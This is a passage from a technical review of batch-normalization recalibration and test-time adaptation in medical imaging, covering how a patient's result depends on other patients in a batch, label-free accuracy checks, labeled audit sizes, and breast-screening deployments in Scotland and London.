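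Secure aggregation could also make shared statistics less revealing. A channel's pooled variance equals the average of its squared activations minus the square of its overall mean. If each hospital submits its mean and its average squared activation, the server can compute the correct pooled statistics from the totals without seeing any individual hospital's statistics. However, secure aggregation would hide the individual reports that the median defense needs, so a federation that adopts it would need another way to detect faulty statistics.

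## Tests of whether one patient's result depends on other patients

A hospital that keeps its own normalization statistics, whether or not it is in a federation, can apply the same statistics to every patient. With batch-adapted inference, however, a patient's result depends on who else is in the batch. Medical studies have rarely measured this dependence, but arithmetic and tests on other kinds of data show that it can be large.

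### The same scan in two batches

With stored or frozen statistics, the network's output f(x₁) for a scan x₁ depends only on that scan. With batch-adapted inference, the output f(x₁; x₂, …, xₙ) also depends on the other scans in the batch, because every normalization layer uses a mean and standard deviation computed from all n scans.

In the worked example's channel, healthy cases average 0 and diseased cases average 4 on the original scanner. Recalibration puts the cut-off at the batch mean, which is 4 times the share of diseased cases. With the same scan, scanner and learned weights, a patient with a value of 1.0 tests negative if half the batch is diseased, because the cut-off is 2, but positive if 10% is diseased, because the cut-off is 0.4.

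The mean of a small batch also includes the patient's own value, x. If the other n − 1 values sum to S, the patient tests positive when x > (x + S)/n, which rearranges to x > S/(n − 1). The software therefore flags any patient whose value is above the average of the other patients' values.

If a clinic with 10% prevalence reads scans in random batches of eight, the patient with a value of 1.0 tests positive in about 85% of possible batches. Two readings of this patient, each batched with different patients, disagree 26% of the time. The table shows the same calculation averaged over all healthy patients.

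| Scans in the batch | Healthy patients whose result changes on a second reading |
|---|---|
| 8 | 22% |
| 32 | 11% |
| 100 | 6% |

Fewer than 1% of diseased patients get a different result, because most of their values lie far above any likely cut-off. With frozen statistics, nobody's result changes.

Larger batches help because they bring the batch's statistics closer to those of the whole population, as *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) explains. The improvement is slow. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) points out that the error in a batch mean shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so halving the error takes four times as many scans. Accuracy levels off sooner: Nado and colleagues found that batches of 100 corrupted photographs gave strong results and that larger ones added little. A hospital that chose its batch size by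 accuracy alone could therefore stop at a size where a patient's result still changes with the other patients in the batch.

### Measurements on medical images

No medical study appears to have classified the same scans alongside different patients' scans and counted how many results changed. The fatty-liver study by Vianna and colleagues allows a rough estimate. At their second hospital, the recalibrated network correctly classified 72.2% of images in a balanced batch (half healthy, half fatty liver) and 22.7% in an all-healthy batch. Even if it classified every fatty liver in the balanced batch correctly, it must also have classified at least 44% of the healthy images in that batch correctly. If the healthy images in the two batches were similar, at least about 22 in every 100 would change from correct to wrong when the batch contained no fatty livers. The accuracies are uncertain by several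 percentage points, and a batch with no disease is an extreme case.

*DLTTA* (2022) comes closest to a test of reading order. It adapted networks to a sequence of retinal scans in five random orders and found that the order had little effect on the average Dice score for outlining retinal layers, both for its own method and for the others it compared. However, the average can stay the same while one patient's outline improves and another's gets worse. Random orders of the same scans also differ less from one another than a worklist sorted by urgency differs from one sorted by appointment time.

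Karani and colleagues tested whether later patients' results depend on the first patient. To save time, they started each new scan's adaptation from the settings reached for the first scan at that hospital. Starting from the source settings instead gave similar results, so a poor start from the first patient would probably do little lasting harm. Their method adapts a small module in front of the network to each scan, so it has a chance to correct a bad start, whereas statistics taken from a batch have no later step that could correct them.

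Average performance can stay stable while individual results change a lot. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, retrained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the training batches. For a typical X-ray, the highest predicted probability across the 50 versions was about 12 times the lowest, and the AUC on a large test set did not fully reflect this variation. The variation came from training, so it doesn't measure how much a patient's result depends on the rest of the batch at inference. It shows that a study of batch dependence has to compare results patient by patient.

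### Measurements on photographs, video and text

The most direct test of whether an image's result depends on the others in its batch used photographs. Hajaj and Gillies (2018), in *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure*, trained a network on batches of ten images, one from each CIFAR-10 category. They then took a test batch of ten images that the network classified confidently, and replaced each in turn with the same image, which the network had misclassified on its own. Every time, the network assigned this image to the category missing from the batch. An image that the network had classified confidently kept its label in all ten positions.

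When all the test batches were balanced in this way, the error of a 20-layer network fell from 4.5% to 1.0%. The network had learned to work out a difficult image's category from the other nine. It learned this by training only on balanced batches, so ordinary training should produce a weaker effect. But medical developers sometimes balance their batches when a disease is rare. A network trained on batches that were always half diseased might tend to label a healthy case as diseased when a batch has no diseased cases.

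On subsets of ImageNet, balanced batches cut the error by 81% with 10 images per batch, 54% with 50 and 33% with 100.

*TaskNorm* (2020) studied networks that learn new categories from a few labeled examples. When a network normalized using the test images, its accuracy dropped dramatically if it processed them one at a time or one category at a time instead of all together. The other kinds of normalization tested gave identical results in all three cases. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) varied only the grouping of video clips into batches. The unadapted model's accuracy did not change, but the adaptation method that scored highest on random batches fell far behind another when the batches were sorted by category.

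Even a frozen network can give slightly different answers in a batch, and a careful test has to separate this from the effect of shared statistics. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) uses a protocol that would suit medical imaging:

1. Run each input alone.
2. Run it alone again, as a control.
3. Run it in a batch and count the predictions that changed.

Running a small language model with frozen weights in batches of 32 changed 62 of 32,640 predictions (0.19%), and the control changed none. All 62 were among the 4.3% of predictions where the two leading options were almost tied. Rounding is the likely cause, because the model has no batch statistics. In a medical test, the additional changes from batch-adapted inference beyond this baseline would measure the influence of other patients.

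### Scores with and without help from the batch

Researchers can remove this influence when they score a method. Li Combeau and colleagues compared two ways of scoring in the study described earlier, where networks must classify images from earlier collections and a new one.

In the test-batch protocol, which is common in adaptation research, the network normalizes each image with its batch's statistics. In the batch-independent protocol, predictions may not depend on the batch. The network adapts to the unlabeled images from the new collection, then freezes the resulting statistics and uses them for every test image. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over all collections and six benchmarks.

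| Where the statistics come from | Test batches | No old images kept | 200 old images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The batch under test | Collections mixed | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| The batch under test | One collection each | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| The new collection, then frozen | Either | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| Training (no adaptation) | Either | 43.4 | 58.3 |

The first two rows describe the same networks and images. Regrouping the images into different batches changed accuracy by 7.0 points in one case and 2.7 in the other.

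Whether adaptation looks worthwhile also depends on the protocol. Without old images, adaptation scored 10.5 points higher than no adaptation when the network could use mixed test batches, and 1.5 points lower when it could not. A hospital that relied on a test-batch score but installed the network with frozen statistics could get a very different result than it expected.

DOSE, the paper's method of weighting the adaptation for each image, scored 55.8 without old images and 61.6 with them under the batch-independent protocol. No protocol in the study's comparison scored above 61.6, including those that used the test batch. Adaptation that does not depend on the batch therefore need not be less accurate if each image gets suitable statistics.

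### Consequences for patients and hospitals

The simplest problem arises when the same scan is processed twice, for example because a technician resends it after a network failure or a second hospital runs it through the same software. With batch-adapted inference, the two results can contradict each other, and a clinician who sees both cannot tell which is right.

A hospital may need to reproduce a result years later for a complaint or an audit. If the software was frozen, the hospital needs the scan and the software version. If the result was batch-adapted, it also needs the batch's statistics, or the scans of every other patient in the batch, grouped the same way. Without the saved statistics, the hospital cannot repeat the calculation exactly once it has deleted one of those scans, and an outside expert checking the result for a patient would need other patients' images.

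Follow-up scans are also hard to compare. Suppose the patient's value rises from 1.0 to 1.6 between two visits, which suggests that the disease is progressing. If 10% of the scans in the first visit's batch and half of those in the second's show disease, the patient's normalized value falls from (1.0 − 0.4)/1.56 = 0.38 to (1.6 − 2)/2.24 = −0.18.

Computing the statistics causes almost no delay. *Tempora* (2026) found that modified forward passes added at most 1.2 milliseconds per batch, while methods that retrain weights added 56 to 154. Waiting for enough patients to fill a batch takes much longer. If a scanner finishes one scan every 15 minutes, the first patient in a batch of eight waits an hour and 45 minutes for the other seven, and the first in a batch of 32 waits almost eight hours. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* adapts to one patient at a time partly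 because hospitals need results on demand.

Batch dependence also weakens studies that validate the software. Nado and colleagues conjecture that, in the worst case, the precision of an accuracy estimate depends on the number of batches rather than the number of examples. A trial of 800 patients in batches of eight could then estimate accuracy no more precisely than 100 independent results would.

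Security research has shown that manipulated inputs in a batch can change the results of other cases. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) examines this type of risk.

### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | Does a result depend on other patients? | Can the hospital reproduce it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen site calibration | Only on the calibration pool, which is the same for everyone | Yes, with the saved statistics | Errors in the pool affect every later patient |
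| Per-patient statistics | No | Yes, with the patient's scans | Unusual anatomy or disease distorts the correction |
| Logging each batch's statistics | Yes | Yes, with the log | Repeat readings still disagree and patients still wait |

#### Frozen site calibration

Nado and colleagues computed the statistics from the first batch of 500 images with each corruption, then froze them for all later batches with that corruption. Performance fell only marginally, so nearly all the benefit comes from adapting the statistics to the type of corruption rather than to each batch.

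Their first batch was large and had the usual mix of categories, but a hospital's first batch may not have that mix. If the calibration pool has 10% disease, the cut-off stays at 0.4, and the patient with a value of 1.0 tests positive at every reading. If that patient is healthy, every reading is wrong, and about a third of other healthy patients get a false positive. Freezing makes such errors consistent, so they are easier for a hospital to find and correct with one new calibration.

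Results from before and after a hospital recalibrates are not directly comparable. The hospital can solve this by keeping both sets of statistics and rerunning the model on a patient's earlier scan with the newer set.

A hospital can also keep the original statistics and try to improve accuracy by averaging predictions over altered copies of each scan, which doesn't make any scan's result depend on another. *When Online Adaptation Hurts* trained a heart MRI network on Siemens scans and tested it on Philips, GE and Canon scans. The unadapted network had an average Dice score of 76.8, and replacing its statistics with those of the test batch lowered the score to 67.4. Averaging the unadapted network's predictions over 28 resized and flipped copies of each image raised its score to 77.9, or 78.2 in another of the paper's tables. The gain is small and requires running the network 28 times per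 image. The paper is a self-described research draft without patient counts or uncertainty ranges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

#### Per-patient statistics

Computing the statistics from each patient alone removes all influence from other patients. *UNISELF* describes a method for outlining multiple sclerosis lesions that normalizes each scan by itself, and it cites independence from batch size as an advantage in clinical workflows. Valanarasu and colleagues likewise reset their network after every case.

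Using statistics from a single image can lower or raise accuracy. Dong and colleagues found that it lowered the score for eight of 24 pairs of sites. But *A novel deep learning based hippocampus subfield segmentation method* reports that a network trained on one scan at a time worked significantly better with the new scan's own statistics than with stored ones. This fits the earlier suggestion that networks trained on small batches should tolerate single-scan statistics better. *SITA* (2021) reduces noise in the estimate by computing statistics over altered copies of the image, but the copies show the same anatomy and disease, so they cannot correct for an unusual patient.

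Follow-up remains a weakness of per-volume statistics, because a growing lesion changes the patient's own statistics. Suppose the lesion in the earlier example grows threefold, from 10% to 30% of the scanned volume. The outlined volume, including false positives, would grow 2.6-fold with stored statistics but only 1.9-fold with per-volume statistics.

Some newer systems also avoid shared calculations between patients, and they seem to lose little accuracy. *T3* (2025), which adapts medical vision-language models by merging two models for each image, processes one image at a time for this reason. Across four kinds of medical image, its accuracy was within one point of the best result from batches of up to 256. *T3* does not use batch statistics, so this result is weak evidence of how much accuracy recalibration would lose by processing images one at a time.

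#### Logging the statistics

This record takes little storage. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 normalized channels, so a mean and a variance for each take about 0.2 megabytes per batch. With the record and the software version, a hospital can repeat any past calculation. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026), which describes software that adapts medical imaging models to new sites, notes that records help trace model updates, and regulators may require them.

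With a log, a hospital can explain a contradictory result afterward but not prevent it. It can also make follow-up scans comparable by rereading the older scan with the newer scan's statistics. But the log can reveal information about individual patients, as a federation's shared statistics can, so the hospital would have to protect it like medical records.

Logging works best when added to frozen site calibration, where one saved record covers every patient until the next calibration. Batch-adapted inference would need to be clearly more accurate to justify its extra burden, and neither Nado and colleagues' freezing test nor the medical results so far show that it is.

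### Whether human readers have the same problem

Radiologists also read scans in sequence, and a faint shadow may look more suspicious after twenty normal scans than after a run of obvious cancers. Two radiologists often disagree about the same image. If hospitals accept this, it may seem unfair to require that software's results not depend on the previous patient.

The comparison is partly fair, but the two influences can work in opposite directions. A radiologist who knows that disease is rare in a clinic has good reason to ask for stronger evidence before calling a scan abnormal. Recalibration instead lowers the cut-off when disease is rare. A radiologist to whom faint shadows stand out after many normal scans would be making a mistake more like the software's.

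Hospitals can also address a radiologist's bias by asking a second radiologist who has not seen the same worklist, and by having the first look at the scan again and explain the decision. Software that normalizes with the batch does not show when other patients have affected its result. If the radiologist and the software work through the same list, a run of healthy patients could push both toward false alarms at once, which would make the software less useful as a second opinion.

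A direct test would have radiologists, batch-adapted software and software with frozen statistics read the same scans twice, weeks apart, alongside different patients' scans each time. The number of changed results would show which of the three depends most on the other patients. No such study seems to exist, so batch-adapted software may turn out to be more consistent than radiologists. It would still be less consistent than the same network with frozen statistics, which a hospital can have at almost no extra cost.

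## Tests of ways to check recalibration without labels

A hospital wants to know whether recalibration helped before it has reference diagnoses, such as biopsy results, to compare with the network's output. Unlabeled images alone cannot distinguish the effects of a new scanner from those of a different mix of patients, so every label-free check assumes something about what changed. Few researchers have tested these assumptions on medical images.

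### Average and thresholded confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the class it chooses. The simplest check takes the average confidence on the new site's images as an estimate of accuracy. This assumes that predictions made with 85% confidence are right 85% of the time, which often fails on unfamiliar images. Two refinements use labeled images from the source:

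- **Difference in confidence** starts from the network's accuracy at the source and subtracts the fall in average confidence between source and target.
- **Thresholded confidence** sets a threshold on source images so that the share above it equals the network's accuracy there. If the network is right on 95% of source images, 95% of them lie above the threshold. The share of target images above the same threshold is the estimate.

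Both assume that the link between confidence and correctness survives the move to a new hospital.

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested these checks on Camelyon17. They trained networks of about a dozen architectures and adapted them to the held-out fifth hospital with Tent, which does more than recalibrate. The table shows each estimate's average distance from the true accuracy across the networks, in percentage points. The last two rows use agreement between networks, which the next part explains.

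| Check | Unadapted networks | After Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 21.7 | 6.9 |
| Difference in confidence | 17.3 | 3.4 |
| Thresholded confidence | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Agreement between networks | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| Agreement line | 12.9 | 2.3 |

The estimates were much better after adaptation, but a hospital has to compare estimates from before and after to see whether adaptation helped. True accuracy rose from about 66% to 86% in this experiment. If thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy by 15 points before adaptation and by 3 points after, the 20-point gain would look like 8 points.

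The comparison includes results for recalibration alone on corrupted photographs but not on Camelyon17. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, recalibration cut the error of thresholded confidence from 8.3 to 3.7 points. On corrupted ImageNet images, it raised that error from 4.0 to 7.4 points but cut the error of average confidence from 17.3 to 2.9. The best check therefore depends on the images, and a hospital cannot tell which is best without labels.

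### Why confidence can rise while accuracy falls

In the worked example, healthy cases average 0, diseased cases average 4, and the cut-off is 2. Suppose a new scanner reduces contrast, so that every value is only a quarter as far from 2 as before. Healthy cases now average 1.5 and diseased cases 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group. The stored cut-off separates the groups as well as before, but every case lies closer to it, so the network's confidence falls.

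If 10% of the new hospital's patients have the disease, recalibration moves the cut-off toward the healthy group, as shown earlier. It also divides by a smaller standard deviation than in training, because fewer cases are diseased. This puts the two groups 2.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.8 in training, and the learned weights turn the wider gap into more extreme probabilities. The table assumes that the network's probabilities were exactly right at the source, where half the cases were diseased.

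| | Stored statistics | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 98% | 69% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 92% |
| Estimate from thresholded confidence | 88% | 90% |
| Share of patients called diseased | 12% | 41% |

Recalibration scores better on both confidence checks, although it lowers accuracy by 29 points. For example, the prediction for a healthy patient whose value was 1.5 on the source scale changes from 62% healthy to 99.8% diseased.

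The same thing can happen in real networks. Kim and colleagues ran Tent on Camelyon17 with many different settings and picked the version with the lowest average entropy, which is the most confident one. Across four groups of settings, that version was on average 32 points less accurate than the best one. When only the learning rate varied, the gap was 48 points. The version with the highest accuracy on labeled source images was within 1.4 points of the best in all four groups. Entropy is an especially poor check on Tent because Tent is designed to lower it. Plain recalibration isn't, but the earlier example shows that it can still raise confidence as a side effect.

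### Agreement between networks

Networks that learned the same task tend to agree more often when they are accurate, and measuring agreement needs no labels. The simple version takes the share of target images on which two networks agree as an estimate of their accuracy. Kim and colleagues used a more elaborate version that fits a line:

1. The developer trains a collection of networks and measures each one's accuracy on labeled source images.
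2. For every pair of networks, the software measures how often the two agree at the source and at the new hospital.
3. It converts these percentages to positions on a bell curve and fits a straight line that predicts agreement at the new hospital from agreement at the source.
4. It applies the same line to each network's source accuracy.

The estimate is

target accuracy = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b)

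where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the line. With a = 0.75 and b = 0, a network that is 95% accurate at the source should be about 89% accurate at the new hospital.

The method assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line. On Camelyon17, unadapted networks barely followed a line, which fits the earlier finding that source accuracy hardly predicts accuracy at the fifth hospital. The R², which is 1 when all points lie on the line, was 0.33 for accuracy and 0.15 for agreement. After adaptation with Tent, both rose to 0.97.

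Kim and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which two classes lie at equal distances on either side of the decision boundary. If a new site changes only those distances and the spread within each class, the source and target accuracies of all linear classifiers fall on the same line. They found that recalibration brings real networks close to this condition. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, it raised the similarity between the source and target directions of the class averages from 0.69 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

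The linear relationship also held on several sets of photographs where adaptation either did not improve accuracy or reduced it. This is encouraging because a useful check must detect harm as well as benefit.

However, prevalence does not change in the balanced Camelyon17 test set, and the model does not hold when it does. In the worked example, recalibration at 10% prevalence leaves the healthy group 0.4 below the cut-off and the diseased group 3.6 above it. Rescaling equal distances cannot produce this difference. If several networks recalibrate on the same unrepresentative pool, their cut-offs probably all move in the same direction, so the networks can agree on wrong answers.

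The method also needs a collection of networks and labeled source images, so the developer would have to run it or supply these materials. The amount of source data is a smaller obstacle, since the agreement line still gave better estimates on Camelyon17 than the other checks when it used only 1% of that data. *AETTA* (2024) proposes another label-free accuracy estimator, designed for networks that adapt.

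### Quality estimates for segmentation

Confidence is a weak guide to how good an outline is because most voxels are easy background. In Dong and colleagues' tests, picking the most confident prediction worked worse than averaging several.

Reverse classification accuracy instead estimates the Dice score of one outline by using it as training data:

1. The software treats the network's outline of a new scan as correct and trains a small segmentation model on that scan alone.
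2. The small model outlines a set of reference scans that already have expert outlines.
3. The software calculates the Dice score on each reference scan and reports the highest as its estimate.

A model trained on a good outline should succeed on at least one reference scan, while a model trained on a bad outline should fail on all of them. Taking the highest score allows for reference patients whose anatomy differs from the new patient's.

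If the reference scans come from the training hospitals, the small model has to transfer from the new scanner back to the old ones, so a low score may reflect the scanner change instead of a poor outline. Registration, which warps the new scan onto each reference scan and carries the outline along, depends less on brightness and could replace the small model. The hospital can also score two outlines of the same scan, one made with stored statistics and one with recalibrated statistics. The scanner change lowers both scores, so the difference between them is more informative than either score alone.

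Reverse classification accuracy suits organs better than lesions. A kidney has a typical shape and position, but a tumor can be almost anywhere, and a scan without a tumor gives the small model nothing to learn from. None of the recalibration experiments described earlier used this method, so its value for checking recalibration is unproven.

Another approach is to score how plausible an outline looks, as Karani and colleagues' autoencoder does. This can detect a hole in a liver outline, but not a smooth outline in slightly the wrong place.

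### Sequential tests on entropy

The checks so far compare two fixed sets of images. A hospital that runs a network for months would prefer a test it can repeat after every scan, but ordinary significance tests give more and more false alarms when repeated this way.

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, avoid the problem by treating the test as a betting game:

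1. The developer records the network's entropy on held-out source images, which need no labels.
2. For each new image, the software finds u, the share of source entropies that are lower than the new one. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5.
3. The software starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + ε(u − 0.5) after each image. The bet ε lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on earlier images.

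If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore check the wealth after every scan and stop when it reaches 20. If ε were 1 and every new image had a u of 0.7, the wealth would reach 20 at the 17th image.

On corrupted photographs, the test detected even a slight change in brightness. Bar and colleagues used no medical images, and their networks used layer or group normalization, so they did not test recalibration. They warn that a change in the mix of classes could trigger the test even when the images themselves are the same.

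The test detects a change in entropy, not a loss of accuracy. With the low-contrast scanner described above, u averages about 0.93 with stored statistics and 0.65 after recalibration. By this measure, the recalibrated network looks more like it did at the source, even though its accuracy has fallen from 98% to 69%.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for a rise in the error rate. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper confidence bound on the source error by more than a chosen tolerance. With labels, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, whatever the shift and however the network adapts, as long as the data are independent.

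Without labels, the software counts uncertain predictions in place of errors and subtracts the share of source predictions that were uncertain but correct. It uses labeled source images to reset the threshold for "uncertain" each time the network adapts. The limit on false alarms depends on an added assumption, roughly that uncertain but correct predictions do not become much more common at the new site. The low-contrast scanner violates this assumption because it makes the network uncertain about cases it classifies correctly.

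Schirmer and colleagues report that the alarm reliably detected real rises in error and gave no false alarms across a range of datasets and adaptation methods. But the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that error has stayed low, because the guarantee limits false alarms, not missed ones, and a network that is confidently wrong may not trigger it. Averaging over the whole period since deployment also delays detection. For example, if the error is 5% for the first 1,000 scans and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 500 scans to reach a limit of 10% (5 percentage points above a source error of 5%), even if the software counts every error.

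### Distance between stored and target statistics

A hospital that recalibrates already has both sets of statistics, so the cheapest check is to compare them. For each channel, one common distance is

(μ_target − μ_source)² + (σ_target − σ_source)²

and the software can average it over a layer or the whole network. Using this as a check on recalibration assumes that a large distance means a large scanner effect, and therefore a large benefit.

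The distance alone can't be used to tell whether recalibration will help. In the earlier example, the two sites have the same mean and variance and therefore the same distance, but recalibration helps one and harms the other.

The distance is more useful for checking the calibration pool. The hospital can randomly split the pool in half, keeping each patient's scans together. If the halves differ from each other nearly as much as the whole pool differs from the stored statistics, the pool is too small. Repeating the calculation every month can also reveal a scanner update that nobody reported to the software team.

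The change in a network's explanation maps is another measure of how far adaptation has moved the network. Bahumanya and colleagues suggest logging this change as a label-free signal that the network may no longer rely on the same evidence. However, in 54 of their runs the AUC changed by less than 0.02 while the calibration error rose by more than 0.05, and 51 of those runs used methods that leave the maps unchanged.

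### The share of positive predictions as an alarm

The low-contrast example contains one number that does reveal the problem. Only 10% of the patients have the disease, but the recalibrated network calls 41% of them diseased. A hospital that knows its prevalence can calculate the share that it should expect:

expected share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the network detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. With the values from the source, the expected share here is 12%.

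Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) show how informative this share can be in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. They trained a ResNet-50 on patches from one Camelyon17 hospital and applied it to patches from others, about half of which contain tumor. The table gives the share of patches that the network called normal.

| Target hospital | Truly normal | Called normal, unadapted | Called normal after entropy minimization |
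|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

At hospital 5, the unadapted network had a balanced accuracy of 64.2% and classified 85% of patches as normal. Together, these figures imply that it detected only about 29% of tumor patches but correctly classified 99% of normal ones. After entropy minimization, the method behind Tent, the network classified every patch as normal.

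According to Nielen and colleagues, the collapse begins when the new stain moves many tumor patches across the decision boundary into the group of normal ones. Entropy minimization makes each prediction more confident whether or not it is right, so it pulls the mixed group together and draws in more of the remaining tumor patches. Each update then starts from a more lopsided set of predictions. At hospital 4 the groups were still mostly separate, and the same procedure improved the balance.

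Tent's mean balanced accuracy over all hospital pairs was 87.9%, slightly above the unadapted 87.4%, even though balanced accuracy fell to about 50% on a substantial fraction of the pairs. Mean AUC fell from 97.0 without adaptation to 93.9 with Tent, because the method also gives high confidence to wrong predictions.

The proposed remedy weights each predicted class equally during adaptation, which raised mean balanced accuracy to 96.5%. Equal weights suit a dataset with classes of equal size. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can deteriorate when the classes are very unbalanced, as they are in most clinics.

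Their network used group normalization, so it had no stored statistics to replace, and the collapse came from retraining scales and offsets. The result supports using the alarm for the unadapted network and for Tent, but it does not test the alarm on a recalibrated network. A recalibrated network is likely to err differently, because recalibration pulls the share of positive predictions toward the share of positives in the training set, as it did in the fatty-liver study. At a hospital with prevalence close to the training set's, the alarm would not go off even if the network could no longer distinguish the two groups.

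When prevalence is low, the alarm is also poor at catching missed disease, though it is good at catching large increases in false positives. Suppose that 1% of screened patients have the disease and specificity is 95%. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the share of positive predictions drops only from 5.85% to 5.75%. Detecting that drop would take about 430,000 scans, and a fall in prevalence from 1% to 0.88% would produce the same drop. A fall in specificity from 95% to 90% nearly doubles the share of positive predictions and takes only about 200 scans to detect.

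### A small labeled audit

Missed disease matters most in many uses, and measuring it takes labels. The number of cases depends on the size of the fall that the hospital wants to detect. The usual settings are a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To compare sensitivities p₁ and p₂ in two separate groups of diseased patients, each group needs

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

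where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is 199. With 50 diseased patients in each group, the audit would miss such a fall about seven times in ten.

The audit must include enough diseased patients, so the number of scans it needs depends on prevalence. If each version of the network reads a different group of patients, an audit at 1% prevalence needs almost 40,000 scans. A clinic that screens 20,000 people a year would take about two years to collect them.

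The hospital can reduce the number of diseased patients it needs by running both versions on the same scans, because only patients whom one version detects and the other misses then contribute to the difference. If 12% of diseased patients are detected only with stored statistics and 2% only with recalibrated ones, the difference is still 10 percentage points, but about 108 diseased patients are enough. The number needed ranges from 76, if recalibration never detects a case that the stored statistics miss, to about 200, if the two versions make unrelated errors.

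| Audit design | Diseased patients | Scans at 10% prevalence | Scans at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patients for each version | 398 | 3,980 | 39,800 |
| Both versions read the same scans | 108 | 1,080 | 10,800 |
| One version against a fixed 90% | 86 | 860 | 8,600 |

The last design works if the developer has already precisely measured a sensitivity of 90% and the hospital only wants to know whether its own version is less sensitive.

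Pairing also reduces labeling. Radiologists can find out which version is more sensitive by reviewing only the scans on which the two disagree. If the versions disagree on 5% of healthy patients and 14% of diseased ones, about 550 of the 10,800 scans need a reference diagnosis. Reviewing only these scans does not give the sensitivity of either version, because both may miss the same cancers.

An audit for false positives needs far fewer patients. About 22 healthy patients in each group would be enough to detect the rise in the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 34% in the original worked example. A hospital could therefore start with a few dozen consecutive scans to detect the worst effect of recalibrating on a mostly healthy pool, and collect diseased cases over a longer period.

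Hospitals can collect diagnosed cases faster by taking them from their archives. But archived cancers are ones that somebody found, so they may be easier to detect than the ones where software is most needed. The cases must also come from the scanner under test, and a new scanner has no archived cases.

Adding diseased cases to an audit is also unsafe with batch-adapted inference. If half the audit scans show disease, the network computes its normalization statistics from half-diseased batches and may perform much better than it would on an ordinary day's patients. The audit is valid only if the statistics come from ordinary patients and stay frozen while the network processes the added cases.

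## What has been observed in clinical use

Few hospitals have published what happened to an imaging model after a scanner changed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* counts only a few recent reports on monitoring in routine operation. The best-documented cases come from breast screening, where programs record how many women they recall for further tests and later learn which of them had cancer. Most of these studies ran the model on stored images or in the background, so its output did not affect care.

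### A software upgrade in Scotland

Researchers in the Grampian region of Scotland ran a commercial model called Mia on stored mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each woman a score and recommends recall if the score is above a threshold. Its AUC was 0.95, but with the developer's preset threshold it recommended recalling 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening program had recalled 5.0%. The developer, Kheiron, had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers' scanners, including Hologic's, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic scanner used in Grampian, the Selenia Dimensions.

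Kheiron used labeled screens from Grampian to set a higher threshold for Mia, which exposed a second problem. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% while the mammography machines ran version 1.7 of their software, and 23.8% to 38.6% after an upgrade to version 1.8, although Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader recalled 3.8% to 6.9% of women per month before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it, so the upgrade affected Mia's recall rate far more than the reader's.

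Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. The table shows the results on 45,444 screens not used to set the thresholds. Sensitivity here counts only cancers found at screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset threshold | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| One threshold per software version | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% |
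| First human reader | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% |

The new thresholds cut recalls by almost three-quarters, but Mia detected 277 of the 303 cancers, down from 298. Setting the thresholds took many labelled cases, including 200 confirmed cancers in the calibration set. Kheiron needed 35 more cancers from one upgraded machine because too few women had been diagnosed since the upgrade.

### A background trial in London

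Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography model in the background at 12 London sites of two screening services. The trial covered 9,266 women between November 2023 and February 2024. They had set each service's threshold on older images, mostly from 2016, and raised it after about two weeks because the model was recalling too many women.

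| | Model's recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

The target was a model recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's. The adjustment narrowly met this target at service 1 but left a gap of about 5 points at service 2.

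This adjustment needed no cancer diagnoses, which were not yet available after two weeks. However, a recall rate, like the share of positive predictions, gives little information about missed cancers, and the trial's 73 screen-detected cancers were too few to measure a modest change in sensitivity. The breast-level AUC was 0.98 in both the trial and the earlier stored images, so the model still ranked cases well on the newer images.

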